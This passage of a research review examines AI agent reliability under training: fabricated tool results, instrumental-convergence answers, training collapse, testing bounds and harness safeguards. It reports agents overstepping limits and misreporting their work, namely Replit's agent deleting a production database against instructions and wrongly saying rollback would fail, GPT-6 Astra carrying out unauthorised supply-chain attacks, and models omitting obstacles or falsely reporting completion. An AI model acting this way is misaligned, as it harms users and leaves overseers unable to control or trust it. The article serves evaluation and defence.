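The reasoning version became better at using tools but much worse at recognising when it had none. Its score on the Berkeley benchmark's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so an ordinary test of tool use would have shown only the improvement. Training the model on school mathematics, without tools, also increased its failures to recognise that tools were missing. Every problem in that dataset has an answer, so training never rewarded the model for declining to answer.

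Yin and colleagues conclude that the failures have more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. Their comparison exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because the version without it also learned much less, with reward rising by 0.06 compared with 0.23 for the reasoning version. Failures in the no-tool test rose eight times as much with reasoning. As a rough correction, the rise for each 0.01 of extra reward was about twice as large with reasoning (2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1).

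The effect was smaller in Qwen3 models, which let the user switch reasoning on or off. With no tools available, switching reasoning on raised failures from 12 to 16 of the 296 requests for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 15 to 26 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily produce failure rates near 90%.

### The cost of declining more often

The DPO training used two kinds of pairs. When the tool was missing, the better response said so and the worse one invented a tool and its output. When the tool was available, the better response used it and the worse one refused. This second kind was included to stop the model from becoming passive. DPO removed about 62% of the increase in failures on the no-tool test, but also lost about 48% of the reward gained through reinforcement learning.

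One attempt on one model is too little evidence for Yin and colleagues' conclusion that this trade-off is unavoidable. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) says it has no known resolution. But *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that invented tool calls fell from about 8% after SFT to under 1% after GRPO. Its prompt lists every valid tool at each step, its harness rejects unknown names and returns the valid ones, and about 5% of its SFT examples show an agent recovering from such a rejection. These results show that an agent trained with GRPO can have a low rate of invented calls. *ToolRLA* credits the combination, so they don't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

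Checking tool names won't catch an agent that makes up a result without calling a tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed the tool for checking supply availability from a disaster-relief task. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o made up results without calling any tool, while Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the problem and either declined or told the user. This is only one case, but it suggests that some recent models with strong tool skills can also tell when a tool is missing.

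### Answers about power and survival

Some researchers worry that post-training could encourage more serious actions outside the task, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would adopt these same intermediate aims because they help with almost any goal. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tracked written answers that resemble this behaviour over the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think.

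They gave 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints of the model, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained such reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Answers flagged, of 76 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rise after DPO could be due to chance. Between SFT and DPO, 18 scenarios went from unflagged to flagged and 8 went the other way. A split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both changes were equally likely. The fall from SFT to the final model is better supported, with 13 scenarios losing the flag and 3 gaining it. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% in the final model.

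The peak at step 200 is probably mostly noise. The average over the nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 is 38.0%, almost the same as after DPO. Judging was also least reliable at step 200, where a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers. The data fit a simpler pattern in which the rate stayed level through early reinforcement learning and then fell.

Even if DPO did raise the rate, the model may only have become more willing to follow the prompt. In one scenario, the model is asked how an AI organising a climate conference would handle sceptics, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that follows such instructions more closely would be flagged more often even if it had acquired no aim of its own.

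The later fall also has an alternative explanation. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and this model writes out its reasoning first. If the later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the limit would have cut off more of their answers before they reached a plan. In any case, a written answer doesn't show what an agent would do with real tools, and Alparslan and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that such training is safe.

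### The Echo Trap

Training on an agent's own runs can also collapse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models with PPO and GRPO on four tasks. The agents improved at first and then got worse on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and on a simple choice between two gambles. Their reasoning about the gambles was varied early in training but later consisted of the same fixed phrases.

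Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. If a phrase happens to appear in successful runs, training makes it more common in the next batch, where it can be rewarded again and become more common still. Alternatives disappear from the runs, so the agent can no longer learn from them.

The agents' results usually became more uniform before their performance dropped. In one PPO experiment on FrozenLake, the spread of rewards fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not drop until step 90. Sudden jumps in the size of the training updates came last, and the agents rarely recovered after them.

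GRPO's formula suggests one reason why uniform results are dangerous. *RAGEN* deducts 0.1 from the reward for a badly formatted response. Suppose that all 16 attempts at a task succeed but one is badly formatted. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is tiny here, so the badly formatted attempt scores −3.9, the same as if it had been the only one to fail the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO doesn't score attempts this way and it collapsed too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) adds that when rewards barely vary, the parts of the training objective unrelated to the task dominate the updates.

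Even without a collapse, an agent's written reasoning can become less useful. On Sokoban, the reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 training steps, and in some successful runs it didn't match the state of the puzzle. A reward based only on success scores those runs the same as runs with sound reasoning. Such reasoning would be a poor guide to the agent's next action.

### Preventing collapse

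Wang and colleagues' main remedy is to train on the tasks where the agent's results vary most. In a PPO experiment on FrozenLake, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most varied results delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only the top 50% prevented it. Generating fresh attempts before every update also helped, because the agent then learned from its current behaviour.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, saw the same kind of abrupt collapse with GRPO on Sokoban and WebShop, and couldn't fix it by adjusting GRPO. They blame poor credit assignment, because GRPO gives every turn in a run the same score. Their method trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well the run will go from each turn onwards, and gives credit to turns that raise the estimate. *ECHO* (2026) also assigns credit turn by turn, for an agent that asks questions to narrow down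 a set of candidates. By the end of training, the agent resolved 66.1% of tasks, compared with 17.1% under ordinary GRPO. It became more decisive without collapsing, since it still asked a wide range of questions.

The Echo Trap experiments used models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but larger models can collapse too. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to use a code interpreter. Reinforcement learning collapsed if it started after 1 or 16 rounds of SFT, but not after 8. The 16-round model was more accurate than the 8-round one before reinforcement learning began, so accuracy was a poor guide to stability. The probabilities that its generating and training software assigned to the same text also differed about five times as much as the 8-round model's. The same kind of mismatch caused the collapse that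 Thinking Machines Lab studied.

Other remedies change the runs that the agent learns from:

- *TSR* (2026) samples several possible continuations during training and keeps the best. In Sokoban this helps the agent avoid pushing a box into a corner, after which the rest of the run teaches it little.
- *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how an environment will respond, found that training collapsed quickly when many examples shared a long opening. Taking only one turn from each run solved the problem.

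An agent's behaviour can collapse even while its score rises. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter coding agent whose validation score rose from 29.7% to 33.3% while its average run lengthened from about 36 turns to 76. The number of degenerate runs, in which the agent gave up almost at once, never edited any code, or went on for more than 60 turns and still failed, rose from 23 to 194. The researchers discarded that version because they had checked the runs as well as the score.

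Measuring variety can also miss a collapse. *RAGEN-2* found agents whose reasoning varied in wording but no longer depended on the task. It tests for this by guessing which of 64 tasks produced a given piece of reasoning. If the agent uses the same templates whatever the task, the guesses are right only about 1.6% of the time, which is chance.

### What decides the direction

DPO reduced Gemma's outbursts with no measurable downside, but it erased nearly half of what Yin and colleagues' agent had gained from reinforcement learning. The difference probably depends on how similar the unwanted behaviour is to useful behaviour. Gemma could solve problems without the outbursts, so training could remove them safely. A tool call can be right in one situation and wrong in another, and the two calls can look almost the same. A model that only partly learns the difference will also skip calls it should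 make. DeLoop similarly reduced useful retries along with useless ones.

The training examples therefore need to cover work both with and without tools. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model entirely on runs that used a code interpreter, then tested it on hard mathematics problems without one. The model wrote programs anyway and made up their output. Its accuracy fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. When the researchers mixed in examples that used no tools, accuracy recovered to 49.0%. No reinforcement learning had taken place, so imitation alone can teach an agent to invent tool results.

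The same approach works with rewards. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning When Not to Act* that reinforcement learning can make agents call tools for questions they could answer without them. Their method adds tool-free attempts to every group and penalises unnecessary calls mainly on easy questions. A flat penalty on every call would also discourage useful ones. In three models, the method reduced tool calls by 18% to 25% compared with GRPO and raised average performance by 7% to 10%.

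## What do these findings mean for an agent in use?

An agent can pass hundreds of tests and still fail every day once it handles thousands of requests. Steadier behaviour makes its failures easier to find and fix, but the same failure can then affect many users at once. Training can make harmful actions less likely, and the harness can limit the damage from those that still occur.

### What a clean test rules out

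Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where the 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures at 10,000 runs a day |
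|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but a test of this size can't show that. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has a 3% chance of appearing in 300 runs.

Repeated runs of one task don't count as separate tasks here either. If the 300 clean runs are 30 runs on each of ten tasks, and the agent always passes or always fails a given task, the upper bound on the share of tasks it fails is 26%.

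The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra never tried to bypass a safeguard called Auto-Review. If those tasks count as independent trials, the bound on the rate of such attempts is about one in 18,000, but only for similar coding work.

Any change to the agent can make the evidence out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the prompt, model, tools or workflow changes. A developer who changes the prompt every week and can do at most 3,000 test runs in that time cannot get the bound for any one version below 0.1%.

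Pan and colleagues also recommend concentrating tests on the conditions most likely to cause failures, such as corrupted memory or broken tools. In the flight task, suppose that the booking tool times out just after a cancellation in one run in 1,000, so that 3,000 ordinary test runs would include only about three such time-outs. If the tester instead causes the time-out in 300 runs and the agent handles all of them, its failure rate after a time-out is at most 1%, and these failures would affect at most one ordinary run in 100,000. Testing 300 ordinary runs could not establish a rate that low, but the targeted test doesn't measure other kinds of failure.

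### The same mistake in every copy

Two agents with the same average failure rate can have very different numbers of failures on their worst days. Suppose each handles 10,000 requests a day and fails on 1% of them on average. The first fails at random, so it has about 100 failures a day and rarely more than 130. The second always fails on one kind of request, such as rebooking after the airline cancels a flight, and only on that kind. It also averages 100 failures a day, but if a storm makes that request 30% of the day's traffic, it fails 3,000 times.

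A developer needs one run to reproduce the second agent's failure and another to check the fix. With the first agent, the developer needs 69 runs for an even chance of seeing a failure, and about 300 runs without a failure to show that a fix has brought the rate below 1%.

Consistent mistakes also weaken safeguards that use a second agent to check the first. If each agent is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, both will be wrong in 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates is misleading. They add that a checker with no new information only reprocesses the same evidence. A checker that looks up the fare class in the database is therefore more useful than one that rereads the first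 agent's summary.

### Would a steadier agent have behaved better?

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent also disregarded a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data (Fortune, 2025).

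An agent that reliably followed those instructions would not have deleted the database, but an agent could also consistently ignore them and delete it every time. The press accounts describe only one deletion, so they can't show whether it was a random slip or a repeatable tendency. To find out, Replit could have restored the agent's context from just before the deletion and run the agent a hundred times on a copy of the database. A single deletion would suggest a slip, while sixty would suggest a tendency.

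The agent's own explanation doesn't settle this. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it "panicked instead of thinking", but a model can generate a plausible explanation without access to the cause. There is slightly more evidence that the agent tended to report falsely, since NDTV reports that Lemkin alleged it repeatedly covered up bugs with fake data and reports.

Conversational loops present a different problem, because an agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still never stop. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, persistent memory, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In one case study, a researcher tried four ways to trap two agents, Ash and Flux, in a loop:

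- Asked to watch for changed files until nothing had changed, Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped.
- Asked to keep updating a file and monitoring it, Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the job was complete.
- Asked to compare notes with Ash, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
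- Asked to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a further question, the two agents continued for at least nine days. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, little more than the single expensive data-analysis run that Rabanser and colleagues describe, but nothing in the instructions would have ended it. A steadier agent would also have kept replying. Preference training against repeated calls might not have helped either, because each message was new. The researcher tried each prompt once, which is too few to estimate how often any of these behaviours occurs, but unending background processes appeared in two of the four attempts, which is some evidence of a tendency.

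Shapira and colleagues designed these attempts after an earlier false alarm. An owner had shut Flux down because two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, but a user had been prompting them every few messages.

### A model that went too far

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within scope and authorisation and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model "occasionally" went ahead without asking permission, but it gives no rate or results from repeated runs of the same task, so readers can't tell whether these were isolated slips or a tendency.

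Better figures are available for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs. The share was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

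A rate of 29.2% over many runs shows a repeatable tendency, even though most runs did not include the behaviour. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have recognised the simulation, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. The same model never tried to get round Auto-Review in 54,000 coding tasks, so good behaviour on one kind of work evidently doesn't guarantee it on another.

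Making GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent may have contributed to its problems. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. A model like this could score higher on a measure such as pass^k if the success check ignored permissions. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, so the episode isn't yet evidence for or against any particular training method.

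OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It had resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

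Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops and ended some tasks too soon. OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. The complaints don't show how often these problems occurred, but they suggest that getting an agent to stop at the right point is still a problem.

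### Limits that cover the whole loop

A limit on steps, time or spending can guarantee that an agent stops, whatever the model generates. Most frameworks for building agents offer such limits, but developers can leave them out or put them in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues built a tool that searches an agent's source code for loops that can keep calling a model, tool or other agent without an effective limit.

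The tool scanned 6,549 Python projects on GitHub and reported 74 suspected cases. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common were retries without a cap (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). In 65 of the 68 cases, the loop could run up the bill for model calls, and in 19 it could fill the model's context.

In one case, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the program responds to an empty answer by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again. It repeats this until the model returns something usable, and the conversation grows each time. A limit on an agent's steps has to cover restarts too. Otherwise, an agent limited to 20 steps can take more if another program restarts it whenever its answer is unsatisfactory.

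The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned, but this is a minimum. Hou and colleagues found seven more cases when they reviewed the alerts from two other methods, and their tool can't detect an agent that makes no progress within a limited loop. They read the code without running it, so the study shows that these loops could continue forever but doesn't measure how often they do. The tool's results also varied between scans, because it uses GPT-5.5 to filter them. Three scans of the same 264 projects found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases.

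A step limit guarantees that an agent stops, but it may stop partway through a task. It could stop the airline agent after `cancel_reservation` and before `book_reservation`, so the harness should pass the unfinished task to a person with a list of what the agent has already done. The limit also has to cover anything the agent leaves running. Ash's scripts would have kept running after a limit stopped Ash itself, but a harness could give every background job an expiry time.

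### Safer retries and confirmations

Retrying a call that seems to have failed can do harm if the call actually worked. If `book_reservation` creates a booking but its reply gets lost, a second call would buy a second ticket. The usual solution is to attach a unique code to each intended booking and send the same code with every retry. If the booking system has already processed that code, it returns the first result instead of booking again. Unlike the duplicate-call blocker in the DeLoop experiment, this lets the agent check a flight's status as often as it needs to. The harness should issue the code and handle the retries, because a model might change the code or the arguments between attempts.

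The harness can require confirmation for irreversible actions. Lemkin's instruction to show every change was only text in the agent's context, so it made an unapproved change less likely but couldn't prevent one. Pan and colleagues recommend a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable or alter. The checkpoint compares each proposed action with what the user authorised, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. That person should see the actual call and the records it would change, because the agent's summary may leave out a problem.

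If an agent attempts a forbidden deletion once in 1,000 runs, it would make about ten attempts a day at 10,000 runs a day. A checkpoint that stops 99% of these attempts would let one through about every ten days. This assumes that the checkpoint fails independently of the agent, which might not be true if the checkpoint is a second copy of the model, because it could misunderstand the same things. A fixed rule in ordinary code doesn't have this problem.

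Training mainly makes violations rarer, while the harness can also make them less severe. Replit's response included automatically separating development and production databases, improving rollback and adding a planning-only mode. With separate databases, even an agent that ignores every instruction can delete only the development database.

### Comparing a run with a known good one

Runs of the same task often diverge early, so a harness could compare an agent's first few calls with those of a successful reference run. In the flight task, the reference run begins with `get_reservation_details`. If a new run begins with `update_reservation_flights`, the harness can pause the run before the call is executed.

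The comparison detects unusual runs, which are not always wrong. As an invented example, suppose 5% of runs fail, half of those begin unusually, and 10% of good runs do too. In 10,000 runs, the harness would flag 250 bad runs and 950 good ones, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct. It could reduce false alarms by accepting several good openings and ignoring the order of harmless lookups. The method suits common requests with a settled procedure better than open-ended research. If a reference run contains a mistake, it would also help spread that mistake to every copy.

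In *New Paper*, an article about the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make a related suggestion, which they call speculative, that an agent could explore different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan in use.

### When a person checks the work

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that help a person from those that act unattended. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name is only a nuisance, because the programmer can reject the suggestion. An unattended agent that makes a similar mistake in an industrial plant could cause an accident.

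By one estimate, an agent doing unattended, high-stakes work would need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before its unpredictability stopped mattering. At 10,000 runs a day, that means between ten failures a day and one every ten days. Demonstrating such reliability would take 3,000 to 300,000 test runs without a failure. The estimate is a judgement, and the right figure depends on how much harm each failure does. Ten failures a day may be tolerable if the agent assigns the wrong seats, but not if it deletes databases.

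Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents are on course to reach this level. If agents' reliability scores kept rising in a straight line, they would reach 100% in about three years, but the researchers expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Review can make a less reliable agent usable. If an agent fails in 5% of runs and a reviewer catches nine failures in ten, bad results get through in only 0.5% of runs. Review works best when checking is much quicker than doing the task, as when a programmer reads a short code change. It works less well when the mistake isn't visible in the result, as when a refund looks normal but breaks the policy.

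Reviewing every result soon becomes impractical, since 10,000 results a day at two minutes each would take 333 hours of work. The agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which results to check, because for most models in the Princeton tests it barely distinguished successes from failures. A company can instead require approval for the few actions that would be hard to reverse and review a random sample of the rest. A sample of 300 a day would miss most individual failures, but ten days without a failure in the sample would put the upper bound on the failure rate for real requests at 0.1%.
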